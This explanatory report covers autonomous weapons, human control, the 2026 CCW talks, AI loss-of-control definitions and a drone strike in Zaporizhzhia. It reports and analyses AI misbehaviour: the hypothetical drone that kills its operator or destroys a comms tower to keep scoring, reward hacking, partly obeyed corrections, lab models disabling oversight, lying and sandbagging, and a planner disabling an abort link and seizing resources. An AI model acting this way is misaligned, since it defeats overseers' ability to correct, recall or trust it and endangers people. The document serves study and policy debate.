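An order to clear the box would easily meet some of these requirements, since it sets boundaries and a time limit and includes an abort link. It would be harder to show that anyone could assess the legality of 30 strikes on vehicles nobody had identified.

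The United States and Russia then obtained changes in the last days of the talks. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. They also narrowed the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a Washington Post report that the two delegations also deleted a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. That requirement came closest to what the critics want, because it would have returned part of the choice of target to a human.

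Some of the substance of predictability remained without the word. In den Bosch said the measures on risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is close to requiring predictability but may be easier to satisfy, because an army could understand that its drones make many mistakes in rain and still use them in rain.

In its December 2025 draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns, but the later wording reversed their order to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original. According to another UN transcript, it told the group that it accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

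Türkiye put a narrower reading on record a few hours before the adoption. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that a weapon could carry out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander who set the area, the time and the target profile might already have exercised enough control. The states therefore reached consensus that human judgment is necessary without agreeing that a person has to choose the target.

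### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew during the autumn. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a call to negotiate, according to an ICRC statement reported by Anews. The committee's resolution a year earlier had asked the experts only to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

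The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one party can block a proposal that most others support.

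In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Magnus Løvold, a commentator who favours a treaty, described how the text was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", and overnight it became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three states had replaced the first with "elaborate" and dropped the second.

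In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president gave a similar account of the dispute over the word "negotiate" but did not name the countries responsible. The experts' two-year mandate includes recommending what legal force the instrument should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument remained possible. Løvold was much more pessimistic, because the consensus requirement lets the United States or Russia veto a treaty at the end of the process too.

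Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Supporters could then agree on stronger rules without Russian or American consent. But neither country joined those treaties, and a ban without the main producers of autonomous weapons would have less effect on how the weapons are used.

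### The objection that the standard is too vague

Nobody has fixed a minimum time for looking at a target or a maximum size for the box as a test of meaningful control, and critics of the standard argue that commanders can't follow a rule without such limits. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had quickly become popular without consensus on what it required.

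The speeches after the September session give the critics some support, since Russia and Austria both endorsed human control but meant very different things by it. Russia called it an important element in complying with the law, but kept its 2019 position that each state should decide the form of that control, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and asked for a treaty separating acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

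Defenders of the standard reply that much of the law of war is just as open to interpretation. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and no treaty gives a number for either. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 is no more exact. Crootof proposed treating existing humanitarian law as a minimum, so that nobody could use the new standard to justify less protection than the law already gives. Military manuals and court judgments have made the older terms more definite over time, and could do the same for the new standard.

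That reply is only partly convincing, because manuals and courts need an agreed rule to interpret, and states have recorded conflicting readings of the September text. It would be better to write the standard as limits that an outsider can verify. An inspector could check whether an order had a time limit, whether only a person could change the target profile and whether the abort link worked.

A rule could also base the length of a search on what the commander knows. If surveillance has counted every vehicle in the box and in a strip 5 kilometres wide around it, an uncounted vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would need at least ten minutes to cross the strip, so the rule could end the search after ten minutes instead of an hour. The army's drones would find fewer targets, but a commander would easily understand the rule.

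## The view that literal obedience is already an alignment failure

A shorter search narrows what the drones may hit, but it doesn't account for why the commander wants the search area cleared. Suppose again that a brigade needs the road through that area, this time by noon. The drones destroy 30 military vehicles, all inside the boundary and within the hour. One of them is a fuel truck beside the bridge, and the fire closes the bridge. The brigade cannot get through, even though the attack met every term of the order.

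Many AI safety researchers would call this a failure of alignment, although nothing malfunctioned. They regard "clear the area" as an incomplete instruction, because a human officer would assume things nobody wrote down, such as that the bridge must survive. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment for military AI as the degree to which a system's behaviour fits its commanders' intended goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement, even in novel situations. By that definition, a weapon that stays within its settings can still be misaligned. Having a person pick each target would not necessarily prevent the failure, because that person might also choose the fuel truck without thinking of the bridge.

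### From the commander's intent to a score

In a specification failure, a system does what its instructions or training literally reward instead of what its user wanted. Here, the user wants the road open by noon. A drone cannot measure that, so engineers and planners substitute something that sensors and software can handle, such as the number of objects matching the target profile that the drones destroy in an hour. The software then does whatever scores well on that substitute, whether or not it helps open the road.

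Suppose 300 of the 500 vehicles are military, and 20 of those carry weapons that can reach the road. If 30 drones chose at random among the 300, they would destroy 2 of the 20 on average. If developers had tuned the software to get the most hits per drone, it might steer the drones towards lorries parked in the open and miss all 20 dangerous vehicles, which their crews have hidden under trees. All 30 drones would hit a target, but the brigade would face the same guns as before. The software would have identified every vehicle correctly, so this failure is different from a recognition error, such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

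The idea comes largely from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) explains that designers can rarely write a complex real-world objective into the reward, so they use proxy measures.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) applies this view to weapons. In one scenario, a system is tasked with reducing the enemy's presence, which it measures by the sound of gunfire. It attacks construction sites and firework displays because they are loud. Another scenario involves goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an objective in training that turns out to be wrong in new conditions. A surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and a competent test team would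 probably catch the first.

Correcting one such failure can leave room for another. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes how, when developers patch one way a language model games its evaluation, new ones appear in aspects of its behaviour that nobody was monitoring. The best-known military example follows the same pattern, but the events it describes never happened.

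### The drone that attacked its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused to approve a strike. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". He said trainers then taught the drone not to kill the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

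The society published the story in its summary of the conference. The passage of the summary quoted by Willison (2023) attributed the behaviour to training that had reinforced destroying the missile sites as the preferred option. The story had spread around the world by 1 June.

No such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the society added a correction, reproduced in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023). Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that the service had run one, according to *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought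 experiment.

A thought experiment can still show what a scoring rule rewards. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on four. A drone that obeys scores 6. If it kills the operator before any refusal arrives, it can destroy all ten and score 10. A penalty of more than 4 points for killing the operator removes that advantage, but the drone can still score 10 by destroying the communications tower, which carries no penalty. Giving the drone one point for each refusal it obeys would work better, since obedience would then also score 10. With two points per refusal, the drone could gain by seeking out sites that the operator was likely to refuse.

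The drone has an incentive to kill its operator only if the operator's silence counts as permission to fire, as it does for a weapon with a person on the loop. If the drone can fire only after receiving a "yes", killing the operator ends the attack and the drone loses points. Hamilton's account leaves unclear which rule applied, since he also described the operator approving strikes. Tom's Hardware raised similar doubts, asking whether the operator had approved the attack on himself and why nothing physically prevented the drone from firing at its own side.

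The story also cannot show how likely the behaviour is. Software that learns by trial and error can find only actions that its simulator allows, so the programmers would have had to include an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy, and let it keep collecting points afterwards. A real experiment could have measured how often training produced the attack and tested whether a simple lock prevented it.

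Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war, argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023) that even if the simulation had been real, it would not have been a reason to abandon such weapons. Wood points out that armed forces test weapons to find such behaviour, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review. Wood also notes that critics used the story to call for human control, although the imaginary drone already had an operator who could forbid its attacks. Wood sees the failure as one of alignment, because the drone pursued its task in a way that defeated its users' wider aims.

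Testing works better against failures that testers think to look for than against the rest, as one of Wood's own examples suggests. In 2007, a fault that earlier testing had missed caused six F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and part of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Commanders may also want some inventiveness in their weapons, which makes testing difficult because an inventive drone would sometimes behave in ways no tester had seen. Wood cites two US Army War College writers who would judge autonomous weapons partly by whether they find new ways of fighting and depart from orders to serve a larger aim.

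### Control as setting and achieving goals

If an obedient drone can defeat its commander's purpose, "control" needs a definition that covers results. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable and must not be things that would happen anyway. People can be in control of one goal but not another, even if the first is a step towards the second. A commander can therefore be in control of destroying 30 vehicles but not of opening the road.

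Chin and colleagues set four conditions for control, beginning with the ability to set goals and change them. The order to clear the box sets a goal the drones cannot meet if 300 of the vehicles are military, because 30 one-way drones will leave at least 270 of them. The goal is also difficult to change once jamming has cut the abort link. If the enemy then abandons the road, the drones may keep pursuing a goal that no longer makes sense.

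The next condition is a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Each drone has one, and Chin and colleagues describe lethal autonomous weapons as a case in which AI takes over the entire loop. But none of the drones senses whether the brigade can use the road. To control that result, the commander would need something like a reconnaissance aircraft watching the road, and a way to act on the information it provided.

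A working loop is of little use without enough capacity to respond to obstacles. Chin and colleagues take this condition from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety, and illustrate it with a heating system too weak for a blizzard. The drones have very few possible responses. If a truck stops on the bridge, a drone can attack it or look elsewhere, but it cannot wait for the truck to drive off unless engineers programmed it to. Thirty convincing decoys could use up the whole force.

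Finally, the goals of a system's parts must fit the larger goal. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, misaligned if it jeopardises the other, and irrelevant if it makes no difference. If the larger goal is to open the road, destroying a gun that covers it is aligned, burning the fuel truck beside the bridge is misaligned, and destroying a broken-down lorry far from the road is irrelevant. The drones' software would count each as one hit.

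The same kind of failure happens without AI. Chin and colleagues mention the American bank Wells Fargo, which allegedly rewarded employees so heavily for the number of accounts each customer opened that they created fake ones. The bank wanted more business but paid for a number staff could inflate.

By this definition, the commander of the 30 drones has lost some control, but so has a gunner whose accurate shells crater the road the brigade needed. Chin and colleagues accept this, writing that loss of control in their sense has long been possible and that nobody ever has absolute control. The definition helps identify who lost control of which goal, but it is much less useful for deciding whether autonomous weapons are a special danger, because it also covers a large share of ordinary military failures.

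This view helps explain why adding more rules is not a complete solution. Chin and colleagues observe that enforcing alignment often limits the responses open to a system. For example, a ban on strikes within 200 metres of the bridge would protect it, but would also give the enemy a safe place to park a gun.

### Agents that can misread an order

This view is more convincing for a general-purpose AI agent, which is built on a large language model and interprets goals, plans and uses tools over many steps. Told to "clear the area", such an agent would have to decide whether to destroy the vehicles, drive them away or confirm that they had gone. People made that decision for the 30 drones before launch. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) identifies six ways in which military agents could escape control and considers whether older automation could do so in comparable ways.

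| Failure | What happens | Equivalent in older automation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something its operator did not intend | None |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but replans so that its behaviour barely changes | None |
| Belief resistance | The agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's instruction | None |
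| Commitment irreversibility | Small, separately authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo | Limited |
| State divergence | During a long mission, the operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Partial |
| Cascade severance | One agent's odd behaviour sets off defensive reactions in others until operators lose control of the group | None |

Sahoo proposes detecting absorbed corrections with a correction impact ratio, which divides the actual change in behaviour by the change the operator intended. A ratio of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means it had almost no effect. Before deployment, an agent would have to reach 0.9 for large corrections, such as calling off a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

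Sahoo illustrates the measure with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of them conclude that an important target is nearby. Five minutes later the commander tells them to disregard it. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the instruction and moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the supposed target, a ratio of 0.4. The commander then resets the beliefs the third drone had formed from the false data, and its ratio for the next correction rises to 0.88.

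Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers, including those for the successful recovery, and acknowledges that the measures still need to be calibrated against real behaviour. The scenario shows how a partly obeyed correction would look to an operator, but it gives no evidence that military agents behave this way.

The proposed thresholds may also be too lenient for weapons. If 30 armed drones received an abort command and 27 turned back, a ratio based on the number of drones would be 0.9, so the group would pass even though three drones would still strike.

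Sahoo combines the six measures into a control score equal to the lowest of them. In the scenario this score falls to 0.58, which restricts the drones to reversible actions. The low score comes from the gap between the agents' beliefs and the commander's. The agent's poor response to the correction scores 0.67, which alone would only have led to closer monitoring, so an armed agent could ignore 60 per cent of an order and keep most of its freedom to act.

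### What remains of the view for simple drones

The most serious objection to calling the drones' behaviour misaligned is that the drones ordered to clear the box are not agents of this kind. A drone that only matches images to a target profile has no plan or beliefs to defend, and it never receives the words "clear the area", so it cannot interpret them. Sahoo makes the same distinction, writing that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction" and that a pre-programmed targeting system cannot absorb a correction. If such a drone does not respond to an abort command, the likely cause is a fault or a jammed radio.

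These weapons can suffer specification failure, but they are not misaligned in the strict sense, where an AI system pursues aims of its own that differ from its users' aims. Chin and colleagues write that a thermostat sets no goals, but they also hold that whatever a subsystem does must fit the goals of the people relying on it. In the bridge example, the mistake was made by the people who turned "open the road" into "hit things shaped like military vehicles". They could reduce the risk before launch by asking how an attack might satisfy every setting and still leave the brigade stuck.

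Many weapons may fall between a simple image-matcher and an agent that reads orders. Suppose developers train route-planning software to maximise hits, and the commander sends an abort command in one out of five simulated missions. On an open route with good radio reception, 30 drones score 30 hits if the mission is completed and none if it is aborted, an average of 24. On a longer route through a valley, abort commands never arrive, and the drones always score 28. Training would favour the valley route, even though the software has no concept of a commander and isn't trying to escape one.

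The developers could correct this by not scoring any mission with an abort command. The open route would then average 30 hits and the valley 28, so training would favour the route on which the commander can still recall the drones.

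## The view that loss of control means AI that cannot be stopped

Some AI safety researchers use "loss of control" only for AI that people can no longer correct or switch off. By their definition, nobody has lost control of the route-planning software, because its developers can change how they score it and retrain it. This is so even if an earlier version sent drones through the valley, out of reach of an abort command.

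The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, takes this narrow view. Its summary describes scenarios in which "AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Its chapter on the subject refers instead to control that is extremely costly or impossible to regain. The chapter's wording would cover an AI that engineers could stop only by shutting down most of a country's data centres, but the summary's wording might not, since a path to regaining control would exist.

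Both wordings apply only to general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. A drone that can only fly and recognise vehicles therefore falls outside them, even if it hits the wrong target. The report deals separately with ordinary malfunctions, such as an AI agent that writes faulty code. It also sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct events.

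Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that other official definitions are wider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include an AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Under the bill, a drone that left the box because of a navigation fault would probably count, but 30 drones that stayed inside it would not.

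### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to learn what researchers usually mean by "loss of control" and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for them to estimate its cost. Those outcomes included pandemics, disrupted infrastructure, a war and human extinction.

The scenarios differ in severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and in persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Interrupting the harm may require people both to stop the AI from doing further damage and to halt what it has already set in motion. If an AI had released a pathogen, for example, switching off the AI would not end the outbreak.

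Stix and colleagues use the two scales to define three categories:

- A deviation causes limited harm, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. One of their examples is an AI that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

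An economic loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from an American government assessment of national risks, separates a deviation from a bounded loss of control. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for AI failures of the size seen so far.

That inference depends partly on which works Stix and colleagues read, since they looked for writing about future AI progress. Writers who want to warn about future AI have little reason to describe a small accident. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate to place each scenario on both scales, so their graph could not show an event that was severe but brief, such as a single strike that kills hundreds of people.

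### The argument about superintelligence

The most severe scenarios usually involve superintelligence. The argument that people would lose control of it has four premises: AI will become far more capable than people, its aims will differ from theirs, it will have reasons to resist shutdown, and people will not get a second chance.

Capability here means skill at achieving goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about how to achieve goals. An AI far better than people at these things could foresee and plan around their attempts to stop it. Some versions of the argument require less, such as that of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Stix and colleagues quote and who writes only of a "sufficiently capable machine".

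Greater intelligence would not necessarily bring better aims. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis establishes only that such an AI is possible, so the argument also needs a reason to expect that training will produce the wrong aims.

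An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a small piece of evidence. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. It could still find its way, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), as Chin and colleagues summarise it, treats matching machine objectives to human values as the central challenge of advanced AI.

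An AI could resist being switched off without fearing death. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. An agent can usually do more towards its goal if it keeps running. It will also tend to do better if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more knowledge, technology and resources. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For an agent without advanced technology, gathering resources may take more effort than it is worth, and powerful rivals may already hold the valuable ones.

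Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue from similar premises in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas teaching page, summarizes their thesis that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's.

Their case depends on there being no second attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers lost contact with one probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had most likely leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could fly out to replace the valve, and with superintelligence, the people who would have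 to correct the mistake might be dead.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first moment, if there ever is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Developers can test weaker systems before that moment, but according to an argument in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, applying the results afterwards relies on an untested theory of how an AI changes as it becomes a superintelligence.

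### Doubts about the premises

Moderate doubt about each premise leaves a lot of doubt about the conclusion. If someone gave each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the previous ones were, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 6 per cent. A review in Lawfare calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

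Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed societies. According to a course summary from Aalborg University, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep humans in control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that the main disagreement is over how greater capability would lead to loss of control. If a more capable AI gains power only when people give it access to money, machines or weapons, people can limit the danger by withholding that access, even if the AI has bad aims.

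The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control is enough without alignment. On adoption speed, dkalish adds that profit and the race between the United States and China would overcome obstacles. This argument seems especially relevant to armed forces, which may give an AI more access than they would like because they expect a rival to do so.

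Laboratory results also give some reason to doubt that control is enough without alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, and then made false statements about what they had done, after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The situations were artificial, and the researchers noticed the behaviour. The results show that monitoring can fail when an AI's output depends on who is watching, but not that a future system would defeat every safeguard.

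Critics also question how much it matters that people get only one critical try. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error with weaker AI. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this and that the question is whether people will learn enough. The two sides disagree mainly about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which nobody can measure in advance. If AI improved gradually and no single system could overpower everyone else, developers could also correct many mistakes along the way.

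The quality of the book's evidence is also disputed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers too little of it, and their title suggests that no observation could count against the book's story. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was less dismissive. In an endorsement on the book's web page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but admitted that his doubt might reflect "a failure of imagination".

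The argument gives good reason not to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the probability of each premise is a matter of judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

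### Why present weapons fall outside the definition

The report lists abilities that could help an AI escape control, including making and carrying out long-term plans, deceiving and persuading people, inferring what people believe, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight, and copying or adapting itself. The AI would also need a tendency to use these abilities against its overseers, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so.

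The 30 drones have almost none of this. Their software plans a route and chooses among vehicles, but it has no model of the commander that would let it predict an abort command. The drones cannot copy their software onto other machines, improve it or build replacements, and none stays in the air for long.

People who hold the narrow view exclude today's chatbots and AI agents as well as autonomous weapons. Using research published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. That finding may not last, because the report notes that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would more than triple in the following year.

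| | The 30 drones | AI that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | People choose a poor target profile or boundary, or the software misreads what its sensors detect | The AI has aims that conflict with people's and enough ability to act on them |
| Intent to resist | None: a missed abort command means jamming or a fault | Possible, because shutdown would prevent the AI from reaching its goal |
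| Speed | The attack ends within about an hour | Disputed: hours in some scenarios, years in others |
| Scale | At most 30 strikes per launch | Potentially all of humanity |
| Recoverability | The victims stay dead, but the army can cancel the next launch and change the software | People cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost |
| Who causes the harm | Commanders, planners and developers, through a weapon they chose to use | The AI through its own plans, although people built and deployed it |
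| What testing can reveal | How often the software fails in the conditions testers try | How weaker systems behave, or how an AI behaves when it may recognise the test |

The main limit on testing the drones is which conditions the testers think of. They may never try low sunlight or a new kind of decoy, but the software cannot deliberately perform well in a test and then behave differently in battle. A test of a highly capable AI agent would also have to rule out that possibility.

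The table's categories of blame can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that someone could deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control. That person would also have caused the harm, even if they later lost the power to stop it.

### The same order given to a superintelligent planner

If 300 of the vehicles in the box are military, the 30 drones cannot destroy them all, but after the attack no drone running the software is left in the air to attack the rest.

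Now suppose the commander gives the same order to a hypothetical superintelligent planner with access to military networks. Its developers built it to maximise the probability that no military vehicles remain. Thirty drones aren't enough for that, so even without any hostility to the commander, the planner has a reason to take drones from other units, seize more computing power to coordinate them, or trick the enemy crews into driving away.

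The planner might not stop after it succeeds either. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check the count. Similarly, if the planner is 99 per cent sure that the box is clear, one more search might make it 99.9 per cent sure, and another 99.99 per cent. Each search adds a tenth as much certainty as the one before, but as long as searching has no downside for the planner, it always has a reason to search again.

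The abort link gives the planner a stronger incentive. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the commander will call off the operation before it begins. If the planner leaves the link alone, its chance of clearing the box is 80 per cent of 99 per cent, or about 79 per cent. Disabling the link raises that chance to 99 per cent, so a planner that counts only cleared boxes would disable it.

If the developers subtracted 0.1 percentage points for every search, the planner would search once more, which gains 0.9 points, and skip the next search, which gains only 0.09. If they also set a strict deadline, so that the order concerned only the state of the box at the end of the hour, nothing the planner did afterwards could improve the result. Neither change would protect the abort link, because disabling it during the hour would still gain about 20 points.

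The example assumes that the planner maximises a single score and ignores everything else. Bostrom's paperclip example assumes this too, and also that further checking has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do. Training may produce AI that doesn't maximise anything so consistently. The planner would also need access to other units and computers. The drones never had this access, and a careful army could refuse to grant it.

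### Lethal failures that people can contain

The narrow definition leaves out failures that kill people but are limited in damage and duration. Suppose a navigation fault sends the 30 drones into a town, where they kill 40 people and cause $150 million of damage before the last one explodes. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would not be a loss of control. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation, because the cost is below $1.4 billion and the attack ends quickly.

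Stix and colleagues could reasonably have set a lower threshold. The American assessment used several, and they chose the highest, which was for cyberattacks on data. The assessment counted earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure as national-level events from $100 million in direct losses, or about $140 million after the same adjustment for inflation. The attack on the town would qualify by that standard. Neither threshold reflects the 40 deaths well, because economic loss is a poor measure of how many people a weapon kills.

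Other fields use "loss of control" for much smaller failures. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, or to a remote pilot being unable to command an uncrewed aircraft. A jammed drone would meet the second description even if it went on to hit the right target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Its scale rises to a fifth level, at which corrective measures no longer work. The institute expects the problem to emerge gradually, which makes a sharp line hard to draw. Chin and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers much smaller failures.

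Stix and colleagues defend the narrow usage as a way to avoid "crying wolf". If every stray drone counted as a loss of control, officials might stop listening before a far more serious case arose. They accept that deviations still need to be prevented and may be early warnings. The separate term is useful because the remedies differ. A better abort link and a smaller operating area would not stop an AI that had copied itself across the world's data centres.

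This definition is misleading when someone uses it to reassure the public about a weapon. An army whose drones had killed 40 people in the wrong town could truthfully say that no loss of control had occurred, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term. Investigators would still have to establish why the drones left their assigned area and why nobody called them back.

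## Does the weapon strike what the order meant?

Ukrainian investigators faced this kind of question after a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The New York Times published its own investigation on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic experts who had examined wreckage. Outlook India points out that the finding that the drone chose its own target comes from these sources, and that Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

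### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that crashes into its target and explodes. Russia launches up to 10 of them a day towards Zaporizhzhia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Three days before the strike, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous version there in large numbers. He added that drone detectors no longer kept people safe. These detectors usually pick up radio signals, and the new drones sent none.

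Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the attack in the most detail. Operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to reach an operator, so nobody could call them back. Inside two of the drones they examined, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small consumer computer that the American company Nvidia sells from $249. The computers were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain pictures the drones used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack.

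As the drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall before reaching the target, and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died of her injuries, as did Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

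The first official account was different. On the evening of the attack, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported a statement from the regional administration that a drone had hit the station grounds and damaged cars there. It listed two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy; the third victim died later. The two accounts of the impact are hard to reconcile, unless the blast beside the building also reached the cars or another drone from the group hit the station.

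The evidence that nobody was flying the drone is fairly strong, since it had no antenna and the whole group was radio-silent. But that doesn't show the drone chose a target, because an aircraft can also follow a stored route to a fixed point. The claim that it chose one depends on its code, which only Ukrainian officials and specialists have described. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of the investigation, says reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other drones. The wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article.

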